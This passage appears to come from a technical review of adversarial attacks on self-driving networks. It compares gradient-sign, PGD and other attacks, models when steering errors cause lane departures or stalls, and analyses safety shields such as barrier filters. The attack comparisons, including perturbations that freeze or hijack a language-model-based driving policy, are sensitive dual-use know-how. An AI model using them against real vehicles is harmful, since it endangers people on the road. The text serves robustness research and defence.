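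Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, found a smaller gap in planners that don't see images. Their three planners read 97 numbers that describe the car's motion, its lane and up to ten nearby road users, and return a path of 20 points. The researchers ran the planners live on a test car without letting them control it (an open-loop test) and measured the errors against the path the car actually took. Without an attack, the final point of the path was off by less than 10 centimetres. FGSM at an ε of 0.05 raised this error to between 1.9 and 3.0 metres, depending on the planner and the intersection, and ten steps of PGD at the same ε raised it to between 5.3 and 8.0 metres.

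An ε of 0.05 means something different here because Mohan and colleagues applied it to the raw numbers. It allows a change of 5 centimetres in another car's position, 0.05 metres per second in its speed and, if angles are in radians, about 3° in its heading. The attacker may also change the entries that record whether an object is present by a twentieth of the difference between "absent" and "present". There are only 97 inputs, and the attack works because some of them strongly affect the path, whereas in an image it adds up more than a hundred thousand tiny contributions.

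Part of PGD's advantage in this test could arise even in a linear planner. The loss is the squared error summed over the 40 coordinates of the path. Its gradient is

2(r₁g₁ + r₂g₂ + … + r₄₀g₄₀)

where r is the current error in a coordinate and g is the gradient of that coordinate. Before the attack, the errors are a few centimetres in more or less arbitrary directions, so the first step follows a mixture of 40 gradients with arbitrary weights. That step enlarges some errors more than others. The larger errors then dominate the next gradient, and later steps keep pushing the path in the direction that has already given way most. FGSM stops after the first step.

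The results of Nadella and colleagues are more extreme but harder to trust. PGD raised the typical error of ResNet32 to 2.18 radians (125°) at ε = 0.01, compared with 0.46 radians for FGSM. At ε = 3 the PGD error was 2.42 radians, so raising the limit 300-fold increased the error by only 11%. The network's output may have reached a ceiling, or the PGD program may not have held the perturbation within ε. The figures show that the network can go badly wrong, but they don't establish how small a change is enough, because Nadella and colleagues report neither the step size nor the number of steps.

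One study tested whether an attention module, a set of layers that learns which parts of the image matter most, makes steering networks more robust. The module lowered the squared error by 7–56% under FGSM and by 41–54% under PGD. But ResNet32 with attention still had a typical error of about 1.6 radians, or 92°, under PGD at ε = 0.01.

Iterative attacks don't always do more damage than single-step ones. Chen and colleagues found that Auto-PGD, an iterative attack that adjusts its own step size, caused roughly twice the distance error of FGSM on Supercombo. In the same paper, FGSM did more damage to a stop-sign detector, which still found 61% of the signs under FGSM and 89% under Auto-PGD. Plain Gaussian noise, at 63%, did nearly as much damage as FGSM. A better attack method can still do less damage if its settings are weak or its loss suits the task badly.

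### Why the same attack looks strong in one study and weak in others

At an ε of 2, Wu and colleagues' single-step attack moved the steering nearly three-quarters of the way from straight ahead to full lock. At similar values of ε, the single-step attack moved the steering about one degree in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and a five-step version failed on most images in Deng and colleagues' tests. In the table below, ε is on the 0–255 scale unless otherwise noted.

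| Study | Target | ε | Reference value | Gradient-sign attack | Strongest other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | NVIDIA design, simulator | 2 | Clean output | Mean deviation 0.73 | Universal pattern: 0.13 |
| Deng and colleagues | Three steering networks, road images | 2.55 | Clean output | 16% to 59% of images moved by over 0.3 | 99.9% to 100%, without the same limit |
| Nadella and colleagues | ResNet32, recorded images | 0.01 and 3, scale unstated | Recorded steering | Typical error 0.46 and 0.58 radians | PGD: 2.18 and 2.42 radians |
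| Chen and colleagues | Supercombo, cars within 20 m | Not given | Clean output | 18.3 m | Auto-PGD: 34.5 m |
| Zhang and colleagues | CILRS, CILR, MotionTransformer | 2, 2 and 5 | Clean output | 1.00°, 0.71° and 1.10° | UniAda: 29.2°, 25.6° and 3.54° |
| Mohan and colleagues | Three planners with 97 inputs | 0.05 in raw units | Recorded path | Final point off by 1.9 to 3.0 m | PGD: 5.3 to 8.0 m |

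The evidence best supports a different explanation for each paper. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the main cause is probably the loss, because it combined speed and steering, and their single step mostly targeted speed. They didn't run FGSM with a steering-only loss, which would have tested this directly. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the more likely cause is the network, including the size of its input image.

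Differences in pixel scale don't explain the clash, because the three studies' values of ε overlap once all are converted to the 0–255 scale. It is unclear whether Deng and colleagues' ε of 0.01 limits each step or the total change, since they call it a control parameter and give no separate step size. If each of the five steps could change a pixel by that much, the total could reach 0.05, or nearly 13 on the 0–255 scale. Their attack would then have allowed larger changes than any Wu and colleagues tested, and its weakness would be even harder to explain.

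The number of steps also cannot explain why Deng and colleagues found a weaker attack than Wu and colleagues did. Deng and colleagues took five steps and Wu and colleagues took one, and extra steps at the same ε should help the attacker. The number of steps does matter when comparing FGSM with iterative attacks within a single study.

A difference between targeted and untargeted attacks also looks unlikely, because all three studies pushed the output in a chosen direction. Deng and colleagues set the target for their optimised attacks at the clean output plus 0.3. If their gradient-sign attack had the same target and a squared-error loss, it would try to reduce

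J = (f(x′) − f(x) − 0.3)²

At the clean image the gradient of J is −0.6g, so a step that lowers J has the same signs as the step Wu and colleagues use to push a car to the right. The target makes a difference only once the output has moved by more than 0.3, when the attack reverses direction. But the attack counts as a success only if the output moves by more than 0.3, so some images on which it reached its target may count as failures. This can't be the main problem if the example image is typical, since the attack moved that output by only 0.07.

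The success rate clearly depends on the architecture. With identical settings, Deng and colleagues' rate varied from 16% to 59% across three networks. Their NVIDIA network also differs from the one Wu and colleagues attacked. It takes an image with 49,152 values, less than a third of the 153,600 in Wu and colleagues' version. If the attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of values, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, the smaller image would reduce the effect by a factor of 3.1. If the effect grows with the square root of that number, the factor would be 1.8.

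By a rough calculation, this could account for much of the gap. Interpolating between the rows of Wu and colleagues' results gives a mean deviation of about 0.9 at an ε of 2.55. Dividing by 1.8 to 3.1 leaves 0.3 to 0.5. At the lower end, many images would fall short of the 0.3 threshold, as they did for Deng and colleagues. But the training data also differ (8,000 simulator frames versus about 34,000 road images), and a steering value of 0.3 may not mean the same wheel angle in both. Running both attacks on both networks would settle the question.

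### Why a low gradient-sign error doesn't prove robustness

FGSM tests only one of the perturbations that ε allows. If that perturbation changes the steering angle by 1°, the worst possible error at that ε is at least 1° and could be far larger. A small error under FGSM can therefore mean either that the network is robust or that FGSM failed to find a more damaging perturbation.

One reason for a miss is gradient masking, which occurs when a network's gradients near the clean image are a poor guide to its weaknesses. The gradients may be close to zero, or they may point towards a small error and away from a much larger one. Suppose that changing two pixel values by a and b shifts the steering by

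0.02a + 0.2 · max(0, b − 1)

and that ε is 4. At the clean image, a and b are both 0. The gradient is 0.02 for the first pixel and 0 for the second, because b has no effect until it exceeds 1. FGSM sets a to 4, leaves b at 0 and shifts the steering by 0.08. An attacker who also set b to 4 would shift it by 0.68.

PGD also misses this if it starts from the clean image, because the gradient for b is zero at every step. The usual remedy is to start from a random point within the limit. If b starts at a value drawn uniformly from between −4 and 4, it exceeds 1 in three cases out of eight, and the gradient then leads the attack to b = 4. With ten random starts, the chance of missing the larger error falls to about 1%.

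Some defences lower the gradient-sign error by altering the gradients, but leave the network vulnerable to other attacks. Deng and colleagues retrained Epoch with defensive distillation, which smooths a network's gradients. Gradient-sign success fell from about 60% to nearly 10%, but the AdvGAN attacks remained effective. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the retrained network look far safer than it was.

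A large gap between FGSM and PGD suggests gradient masking but doesn't prove it. The gap could also appear in the planners that Mohan and colleagues attacked because the loss mixes many outputs, and in the networks of Zhang and colleagues because one step can't balance steering against speed. Attacks that don't use the network's own gradients give stronger evidence. If random search, or a perturbation computed on a different network, does more damage than a white-box gradient attack at the same ε, the network's gradients are misleading.

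The growth curve is another way to check whether an attack is working. With a large enough ε, an attacker can replace the image with any other image, so the error should eventually climb to the largest the network can produce. A curve that stays nearly flat suggests a failing attack. The FGSM curve for ResNet32 was nearly flat, rising by only a quarter over a 300-fold increase in ε, while PGD produced errors more than four times as large. The curve that Wu and colleagues measured climbs past the end of the steering range, so it doesn't suggest a failing attack. But they didn't run PGD frame by frame, so their network's worst error at a small ε could still be larger than the one they found.

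## When does a wrong output become a driving failure?

A wrong steering output first turns the car, and the new heading then carries it sideways, so the car doesn't leave its lane at once. Whether it crosses the lane line depends on the size of the error, how long the error lasts in one direction, and how firmly the policy steers back.

### From steering angle to lane departure

The kinematic bicycle model is a standard simple description of how a car turns. It treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel and assumes that the tyres never slide. If v is the speed, L the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and δ the angle of the front wheels, the heading ψ and the sideways position y change at the rates

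dψ/dt = (v/L) · tan δ  dy/dt = v · sin ψ

On a straight road the correct wheel angle is zero. A constant offset δ then turns the car at a steady rate, and while the heading is still small,

y ≈ v² · tan δ · t² / (2L)

The displacement grows with the square of time. If d is the gap between the side of the car and the lane line, the car reaches the line after

t = (1/v) · √(2Ld / tan δ)

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres of space on each side. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a steering offset of 1°, it reaches the lane line after 1.1 seconds, having travelled 16 metres and turned 6° away from the direction of the road. The formula tracks the rear axle, so the front corner crosses the line about 0.2 seconds earlier. After 1.9 seconds the whole car is outside the lane.

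Doubling the speed halves the time, but the distance stays at 16 metres because v cancels. Changing the angle affects the time less than proportionally because the angle enters through a square root. Even an offset of a quarter of a degree takes the car to the line in 2.2 seconds.

Small steering errors can therefore be dangerous. FGSM shifted CILRS's steering by an average of 1.00°. If that angle is measured at the front wheels, and nothing corrects it, the example car leaves its lane in about a second. If it is measured at the steering wheel, which typically turns about 15° for each degree at the front wheels, the car takes about four seconds.

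### Brief and persistent errors

Suppose the 1° error lasts for only three frames of a 30-frame-per-second video, or a tenth of a second. The car moves sideways by 7 millimetres and its heading changes by 0.6°. Even if the policy then only straightens the wheels, the car takes almost six more seconds to drift to the line. Every frame in that time shows the car slightly further off course, so the policy has many chances to steer back. If the next three frames have an equal error in the other direction, the heading returns to normal and the car ends up 1.5 centimetres to one side.

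A persistent error in one direction gives the policy no clean frames, but the policy may still respond to the car's position. A simple way to describe this is

δ = Δ − a·y − b·ψ

where Δ is the shift caused by the attack, and a and b measure how strongly the policy corrects for position and heading. If this feedback is stable, the car settles where the correction cancels the attack, at y = Δ/a. With a correction of 2° per metre, a 1° attack holds the car half a metre off centre, still inside its lane. A 2° attack holds it a full metre off centre, across the line.

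On this account, the car leaves the lane only if the attack's effect exceeds a threshold; a smaller effect makes it drive off centre. The threshold could be lower in practice, because human driving provides few examples of recovery, so the network's correction may weaken near the edge of the lane. The attack may also change how the network responds to the car's position, which the formula assumes stays the same.

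### Attacks on a steering network while it drives

In simulator runs by Wu and colleagues, a gradient-sign attack with an ε of 1 on the 0–255 scale drove the car off the road within several seconds, while random noise of the same strength had little effect. The attack ran at 20 to 30 frames per second on a laptop processor, fast enough to keep pushing the car to the same side.

Their weaker universal perturbation had a milder effect, making the car hard to control at sharp corners because a pattern that pushes the steering left makes it difficult to turn right. A policy that can still hold its lane on a straight road may be unable to steer enough to follow a bend.

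This evidence is qualitative. Wu and colleagues give no speed, number of runs or exact time to departure, so their result can't be checked against the bicycle model. They also attribute the lane departure to the universal perturbation in their conclusion but to the frame-by-frame attack in their results section. They report that networks trained for a second simulator and for a small real robot, the Turtlebot 3, were vulnerable too, but the measurements come from the first simulator.

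A University of Waterloo thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, tests which part of a driving system is the most damaging to attack. Its CARLA agent has two learned parts. A lane detector marks the lane in the camera image, and a steering predictor uses both the image and the marked lane to output a steering angle. The thesis applies white-box FGSM and PGD to each part and measures how often and how soon the car fails.

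Attacks on the steering predictor consistently caused rapid failures, while attacks on the lane detector needed a much larger ε to do comparable harm. One likely reason is that the steering predictor also receives the unattacked camera image, so it has correct evidence alongside the false lane marking, though the thesis includes a variant in which it receives the attacked image instead. Another likely reason is that attacks on the detector are designed to corrupt the lane marking, and many lane-marking errors barely change the steering.

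The thesis also measured steering error offline, to separate the network's sensitivity from the way errors build up as the car moves. Gradient-based perturbations raised the error by orders of magnitude, while random noise of equal size had a negligible effect. Under attack, this agent both made large errors on single frames and failed quickly on the road.

### Leaving the road or coming to a halt

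A policy that controls speed as well as steering can also fail by stopping. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attacked SimLingo, a driving policy built on a language model that accepts images. Without an attack, SimLingo completed all ten routes tested from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA.

The researchers attacked one frame in every ten. If the other nine are clean and the policy makes no correction, the average steering error is a tenth of what it would be if every frame were attacked. In the bicycle model, the car then takes about three times as long to leave its lane, because that time is inversely proportional to the square root of the steering error.

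They compared FGSM and PGD with four attacks designed to be harder to see. DiffAttack and their own method, Adversarial Flow Matching (AFM), use image-generating models to produce an altered image. PerC-AL and NCF change the original image's colours. The first column of results below comes from a separate open-loop test on daytime images, and the other columns come from the ten routes.

| Attack | Shift in planned path, open loop | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions per route | Routes on which the car got stuck |
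|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.64 m | 42% | 15% | 2.7 | 70% |
| PGD | 6.79 m | 23% | 16% | 2.4 | 70% |
| DiffAttack | 1.70 m | 5% | 19% | 0.6 | 70% |
| PerC-AL | 2.21 m | 11% | 26% | 1.4 | 50% |
| NCF | 0.98 m | 0% | 0% | 0.0 | 100% |
| AFM | 3.36 m | 17% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |

NCF is the most damaging attack by route completion, but it caused no collisions because the car never set off. Zeng and colleagues call this "static freezing" and contrast it with "active hijacking", in which the attack forces the car into dangerous manoeuvres. The distinction is clear for NCF but much less clear for the other attacks. AFM, their example of hijacking, left the car stuck on six routes out of ten, and FGSM, PGD and DiffAttack left it stuck on seven. AFM's high off-road rate is better evidence that it sends the car off course.

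FGSM caused the most collisions per route, partly because the car drove furthest under FGSM and had more chances to hit something. Dividing average collisions by the average share of the route completed gives 6.4 collisions per full route for FGSM and 10.4 for PGD.

The open-loop results rank the attacks in almost the opposite order. The three attacks that moved the planned path least were the three that left most of the route undriven, and across all six attacks the rank correlation between path shift and route completion is 0.83. Stalling may explain this. A car at rest plans only a short path, so a small shift can keep it there, and a car that doesn't move sees nearly the same scene in the next frame. With only six attacks and ten routes, the exact correlation means little, but an open-loop ranking would clearly have misplaced NCF.

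The FGSM and PGD results also come from noticeable perturbations. In the closed-loop runs, the attacked images scored 0.51 for FGSM and 0.56 for PGD on SSIM, a measure of image similarity where 1 means identical. AFM's images scored 0.96.

### Planners that choose from a list

A steering regressor's output usually changes gradually as ε grows. The outputs of the four planners in *Off the Rails* can change abruptly, because each planner scores a fixed list of candidate paths and returns the highest-scoring one. A small change in the scores can therefore replace a safe path with a very different one. DiffusionDrive starts with 20 candidates, which it refines before scoring. The other three planners are versions of GTRS and have between 4,096 and 16,384 candidates.

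The paper's attack, DERAIL, runs PGD on the front camera image alone. It rewards paths that surge forward, veer sideways or brake abruptly. Picking the highest-scoring path gives no usable gradient, so the attacker replaces that choice with a score-weighted average of all the candidates while computing the perturbation. The table gives the share of scenes in which the chosen path led to a collision that was the car's fault. Both attacks use an ε of 8/255.

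| Planner | No attack | PGD on the training loss | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 9.1% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 29.8% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 30.7% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 8.0% | 25.8% |

(The paper's conclusion gives a maximum collision rate of 60.4%, but that figure matches the off-road rate of GTRS-DP.)

The two attacks change the image by equally small amounts but are designed to increase different quantities. On GTRS-Dense, the attack that raises the training loss left the collision rate almost unchanged, while DERAIL more than tripled it. A third attack, which distorted the planner's internal representation of the image, lowered the collision rate to 5.7%. A generic attack can therefore make a planner's path worse without making collisions more likely.

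The collision rate also levels off at larger values of ε. In a separate test on GTRS-Aug, DERAIL produced a collision rate of 30% at an ε of 2/255, 51% at 8/255, and 54% at both 16/255 and 32/255.

*Off the Rails* also derives a limit on how far an attack can move the chosen path:

‖τ′ − τ‖₂ ≤ A · L · ε

Here τ is the path chosen from the clean image and τ′ is the path chosen from the attacked one. L is the most that the planner's internal features can change per unit of change in the image, and A is the most that the path can change per unit of change in those features. In DiffusionDrive, A grows as the planner refines its candidates, because each round can enlarge the deviation left by the previous round.

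In a planner that only scores candidate paths, A depends on the gap between the best score and the score of the nearest dangerous path. Suppose the safe path scores 0.9 and a dangerous one 0.7, and each brightness level of ε can move any score by at most 0.02. The attacker can lower the safe path's score and raise the dangerous one's, closing the gap by at most 0.04 per level. The gap is 0.2, so no attack with an ε below 5 can make the planner switch. Above 5, a switch is possible but not certain.

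The paper presents this condition as sufficient for a switch, but its proof shows only that the condition is necessary. The paper also explains the attack's success by arguing from its bound on the path's movement that the planners don't damp perturbations. But even a high upper bound doesn't show that the path moves that far. The evidence that perturbations get through comes from the collision rates.

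Those rates come from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. The planner chooses one path, and NAVSIM uses a bicycle model to simulate the car following it, while other road users don't react to the car. The planner never receives a new image from the car's simulated position, so in this respect the test is open-loop. A collision in NAVSIM means that the car would hit something if it kept to the chosen path. With later frames, the planner might correct its path, though a continued attack might prevent that.

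### Detection errors that don't affect driving

Errors in perception are another step removed from the car's motion. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) attacked two detectors that locate objects in three dimensions from a pair of cameras. For 600 recorded scenes, they passed the detected objects to a conventional path planner and checked its path against the objects actually present. They counted a scene as safe if the planner found a path that hit nothing.

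One PGD step cut the average precision of the detector DSGN from 70.9% to 22.0% on the easiest class of objects. The share of safe scenes barely changed, going from 95.8% to 96.0% when the car kept its lane and from 83.0% to 82.2% when it changed to the right lane. After three steps the detector's precision was close to zero, but the collision rate for right lane changes had risen only from 1.7% to 3.6%.

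A printed-style patch had the opposite effect on the other detector, Stereo R-CNN. Placed at random in the image, it lowered precision only from 56.5% to 53.2%, but it lowered the share of safe scenes in lane keeping from 95.3% to 80.1%. Placing the patch on the car's planned path in the image lowered that share to 54.7%.

They attribute this to where the errors occur. The pixel-wide attack tended to produce ghost objects at the roadside, which sharply lower the precision score but don't block the car as a ghost object in the lane would. The scoring rule may also exaggerate some errors, because a detected box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one by more than 70%, and a planner can steer around a car whose box is slightly misplaced.

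Most of the safety lost under the patch came from scenes where the planner found no path. With the patch at random positions, the planner's success rate in lane keeping fell from 96.4% to 81.2%, while the collision rate among the paths it found rose only from 1.1% to 1.4%. As with the stalled car in Bench2Drive, the label "unsafe" covers quite different outcomes, in this case finding no path and finding one that leads to a collision.

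A steering regressor outputs only a steering command, so every error in its output reaches the wheels. A detector's errors may instead involve roadside objects that don't affect the driving. Errors are therefore probably more likely to cause harm in a steering regressor than in a system built around a detector, though the harm still depends partly on their direction and duration.

### What carries over to real cars

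Tests on physical hardware include delays that many simulations leave out. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked a network on small robot cars travelling at 1 to 2 metres per second. The network picks a target point on the road ahead, and a simple controller steers towards it. They ran each attack ten times, and each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack.

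The steering command deviated from its normal average by 0.018 without an attack, 0.272 under FGSM and 0.419 under PGD. But the perturbations were large. Each standardised pixel value could change by up to 1, which is about 58 brightness levels out of 255, or seven times the largest ε that Wu and colleagues tested.

The higher figure for PGD is also hard to interpret. PGD started from a random perturbation within the limit and took ten steps of 0.01, so the gradient could move any pixel by at most a tenth of the limit, and most of the perturbation was random noise. Computing the perturbation on the car's processor made each frame take about 35 times as long and cut the frame rate by 68.5%, so the car was steering on old images. Delay alone caused a deviation of only 0.067, and added image noise caused 0.196, but the two may cause a larger deviation together.

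Nguyen and colleagues showed that the attacks change steering on a physical vehicle. They didn't measure lane departures or collisions, so their runs don't show that the attacks make it crash. They used a robot whose wheels let it move in any direction, so the bicycle model doesn't describe it well.

Simulated attacks avoid the delay of computing an attacked image because the simulator can pause until the image is ready. On a powerful graphics card, Zeng and colleagues needed about 0.5 seconds to compute an FGSM image for SimLingo, 1.8 seconds for PGD and 6.8 seconds for AFM. A car moving at 15 metres per second covers about 100 metres in 6.8 seconds, so the finished image no longer matches the road. Zeng and colleagues suggest computing a few attacked frames for critical moments or printing a pattern in advance. The small network that Wu and colleagues attacked doesn't have this problem.

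Simple vehicle models also become inaccurate when the steering error is large. If full lock is 25°, the average shift of 0.478 that Wu and colleagues measured at an ε of 1 is about 12°. At 15 metres per second, the bicycle model predicts a sideways acceleration of 1.8 times gravity, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. A real car would slide, and its steering motor would need time to reach that angle.

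Digital tests also leave out whether other drivers make room and whether a person at the wheel intervenes. In the 1° example, that person would have about one second to intervene. A convincing test would let an attacked policy steer a full-size car on a closed track and record its path. Mohan and colleagues did part of this, but their attacked planners never controlled the test car.

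## What can a shield put right in principle?

If a shield's limits on the policy's command are correct, replacing a wrong command with the nearest safe one never increases its error, though it seldom eliminates the error. If an attack can shift the limits, the shield can make a command worse. Designs differ mainly in how they set the limits and what information that requires.

### Fixed limits

The simplest shield is a clamp with a constant lower limit a and upper limit b:

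shielded command = min(max(u, a), b)

A clamp leaves a command u unchanged if it is between a and b, lowers it to b if it is above b, and raises it to a if it is below a. The clamp needs no sensor, so an attacked image can't change its limits.

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) clips part of its planner's output in this way. One layer of the planner's network caps acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), curvature and steering angle at fixed values, so that the car can physically follow the planned path.

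A constant steering limit has to suit every road the car uses. A car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase needs a front-wheel angle of about 15° to turn a street corner with a radius of 10 metres, so the clamp must allow that much. But at 54 km/h, an uncorrected offset of 1° takes the previous section's example car out of its lane in about a second. Tying the limit to speed helps a little. Capping sideways acceleration at 3 metres per second squared would limit the wheel angle to about 2° at 54 km/h. This would prevent a skid, but the car could still leave its lane in under a second. Tighter limits require information about where the car is on the road.

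### Substituting the nearest allowed command

SafetyNet also has a rule-based fallback layer that checks the planner's whole path. The planner isn't an end-to-end policy, because it reads a map, a route and the positions of nearby road users from a separate perception system. But the fallback layer could be added after any planner that outputs a path.

The layer first checks whether the path stays within the car's physical and comfort limits. It then checks for traffic violations, such as running a red light or leaving the drivable surface, and for collisions with the predicted positions of other road users. A path that passes every check goes to the car unchanged. If the path fails, the software generates a list of alternatives aligned with the lane, which hold a speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead or make an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on each alternative and selects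 the one closest to the planner's path:

τ = argmin ‖τ̄ − τⁱ‖₂

Here τ̄ is the planner's path, τⁱ is an alternative that passed the checks, and "argmin" means the alternative with the smallest distance.

In simulation without an attacker, the fallback layer cut collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per thousand miles. It also raised "passiveness" events, in which the car fell behind the recorded human driver and drove much more slowly, from 213.9 to 277.0. On the streets of San Francisco, the layer controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time.

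### Limits that move with the car

A control barrier function, h, is a number calculated from the car's state, such as its position, heading and speed. It is positive while the car is safe, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative beyond it. For a car following another, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, use

h = D − τv

where D is the distance to the car ahead, v is the following car's speed and τ is now the minimum time gap.

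Some older methods required that h never decrease, even far from the edge. That is stricter than necessary, because the car could never use up any of its spare distance. The condition that Ames and colleagues use is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function that equals zero at h = 0. With the simple choice α(h) = γh, the value of h may shrink by no more than a fixed proportion per second. At the edge it may not shrink at all. If noise or a modelling error carries the car past the edge, h is negative and the condition forces it to rise again.

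This turns a rule about the car's state into a limit on its next command. In the following example, dh/dt equals the lead car's speed minus v, minus τ times the acceleration a, so the condition becomes

a ≤ (v_lead − v + γh) / τ

Suppose the car travels at 15 metres per second, 40 metres behind one travelling at 12, with τ = 2 seconds and γ = 0.5 per second. Then h = 10, and the car may accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. If the gap shrinks to 32 metres at the same speeds, h falls to 2 and the limit falls to −1, so the car must brake.

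At each time step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise ½‖u − k‖²  subject to  L_f h + L_g h · u ≥ −α(h)

Here k is the policy's command. The left side of the condition is dh/dt, split into a part that doesn't depend on the command u (L_f h) and a part that does (L_g h · u). This is a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints, and a computer can solve it while the car drives. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed such programs with cars in mind and used them to combine safety conditions with performance goals.

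Steering needs one more step. Because it moves the car sideways only by way of the heading, the steering angle doesn't appear in dh/dt when h is the distance to the lane line. Ames and colleagues handle such cases by placing the condition on a higher derivative. On a straight road, let y be the car's displacement to the right of the lane centre and ψ its heading to the right, and let the gap to the right-hand line be h = 0.85 − y metres. For small angles, the bicycle model then gives

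δ ≤ (L/v²) · [p₁p₂(0.85 − y) − (p₁ + p₂)vψ]

where δ is the front-wheel angle, L is the wheelbase, and p₁ and p₂ are positive constants that the designer chooses. A mirror-image condition for the left-hand line gives a lower limit.

With p₁ = p₂ = 2 per second, a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a speed of 15 metres per second, a centred car driving straight may steer up to 2.3° to either side. If the car is half a metre to the right of centre, the right-hand limit falls to 1.0°. If it also points 1.7° to the right, the limit becomes −0.3°, so the car must steer at least 0.3° to the left. For a single steering command, the barrier filter is therefore a clamp whose limits change with the car's position and heading. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive a related result for linear systems in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, where the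 filter is exactly a clamp under a suitable measure of distance.

The constants p₁ and p₂ determine how early the filter acts. The centred car may steer only 0.6° to either side when both are 1, and 9.4° when both are 4. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this adjustable behaviour with that of set-based filters, which typically intervene only at the edge of the safe region.

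Sometimes no command meets every constraint. If avoiding a collision takes harder braking than the brakes can deliver, the quadratic program has no solution, and the designer must provide another response, such as full braking.

### Barriers inside and outside the policy

A standard barrier filter can keep a car further from an obstacle than it needs to be, because the filter's condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by making the barrier trainable, multiplying each α by a positive factor that a neural network calculates from its observations. The network's last layer solves the quadratic program and outputs the resulting command. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how a change in each parameter would have changed that command, so it can adjust the barrier factors together with the other weights.

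Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, applied the method to a policy that drives from a front camera. From the image, the network estimates the car's distance from the lane centre (d), its heading error, the distance along the road to an obstacle (Δs) and the obstacle's sideways position (d_obs). It also estimates the speed and steering angle, and their rates of change serve as the reference command. The network then outputs the barrier factors, and the quadratic program produces the final acceleration and steering rate. Two barriers keep the car within a set distance of the lane centre. A third is

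h = Δs² + (d − d_obs)² − r²

which is positive while the car is outside a disc of radius r around the obstacle. Xiao and colleagues trained the system on about 400,000 images to imitate a controller that had exact positions.

*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate filter that can be added after any steering controller. The filter is a small neural network, but it needs no training because an algorithm calculates its weights directly from the bicycle model. The algorithm first verifies that the car has a safe steering angle for every direction to the obstacle. It then builds a network that passes safe steering unchanged and clamps unsafe steering to limits that depend on the car's heading relative to the obstacle.

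With the settings used in the tests, the car must stay at least 7.7 metres from the obstacle's centre when pointing straight at it, but only 4 metres when pointing straight away from it. The barrier does not depend on speed, so the filter changes only the steering.

Ferlez and colleagues tested the filter in CARLA on a road with stationary pedestrians. A policy trained without obstacles hit a pedestrian in 199 of 200 episodes without the filter and in 1 of 200 with it. They attribute the remaining collision to differences between the bicycle model and CARLA's simulated car. The filter received distances and angles calculated from the simulator's exact positions, so the tests involved no camera errors.

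A shield enforces only the rules that its designer includes. ShieldNN has no rule about kerbs, and steering away from a pedestrian can take the car towards the kerb. By the end of training, a policy trained with ShieldNN hit the kerb in 30% of episodes, compared with 8% for a policy trained on the same obstacles without it. The policy trained with ShieldNN also relied on it to avoid pedestrians. With ShieldNN turned off, that policy hit a pedestrian in 44% of test episodes, compared with 8.5% for the policy trained without it. Training with a shield can therefore leave the policy's own commands less accurate.

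### Why the nearest safe command is never worse

Let c be the correct command, u the attacked one and p the safe command nearest to u. For a single steering value, the safe set is an interval from a to b, and c lies in it. If u is also in the interval, then p = u and the error doesn't change. If u is above b, then p = b and the error falls from u − c to b − c. This reduction equals the distance the shield moved the command. The same reasoning applies if u is below a, with p = a.

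Commands with several components, such as steering and acceleration, need a more general argument. It requires the safe set to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two commands in the set stays in the set. The line from p to c then contains only safe commands. No point on it can be closer to u than p is, so for every t between 0 and 1,

‖u − p‖² ≤ ‖u − p − t(c − p)‖²

Expanding the right side and dividing by t gives

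2(u − p)·(c − p) ≤ t‖c − p‖²

This holds for arbitrarily small t, so (u − p)·(c − p) can't be positive. The squared error before shielding is

‖u − c‖² = ‖u − p‖² + ‖p − c‖² − 2(u − p)·(c − p)

Removing the last term can't increase the right side, because that term is zero or positive once its minus sign is included. Rearranging what is left gives

‖p − c‖² ≤ ‖u − c‖² − ‖u − p‖²

The error therefore falls whenever the shield changes the command, whatever caused the error. The inequality applies to the combined error, so one component can get worse. Suppose the correct command is zero for both steering and acceleration, and the attack changes only the acceleration, to 3 units. The shield requires the two values to add up to at most 1, so the nearest safe command is acceleration 2 and steering −1. The combined error falls from 3 to 2.2, but the steering error rises from 0 to 1.

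If the safe set isn't convex, a shield can increase the error even of a single steering value. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road straight ahead, so that a steering value is safe if it is −0.20 or less, or 0.20 or more. The correct value is 0.25, and the attack changes it to −0.05. The nearest safe value is −0.20, so the shield avoids the obstacle but raises the error from 0.30 to 0.45. SafetyNet's finite list of alternative paths isn't convex either, so the proof doesn't cover it. Barrier filters avoid the problem because each constraint is linear in the command, so the commands allowed at any one moment form a convex set, even though the positions outside an obstacle's disc don't.

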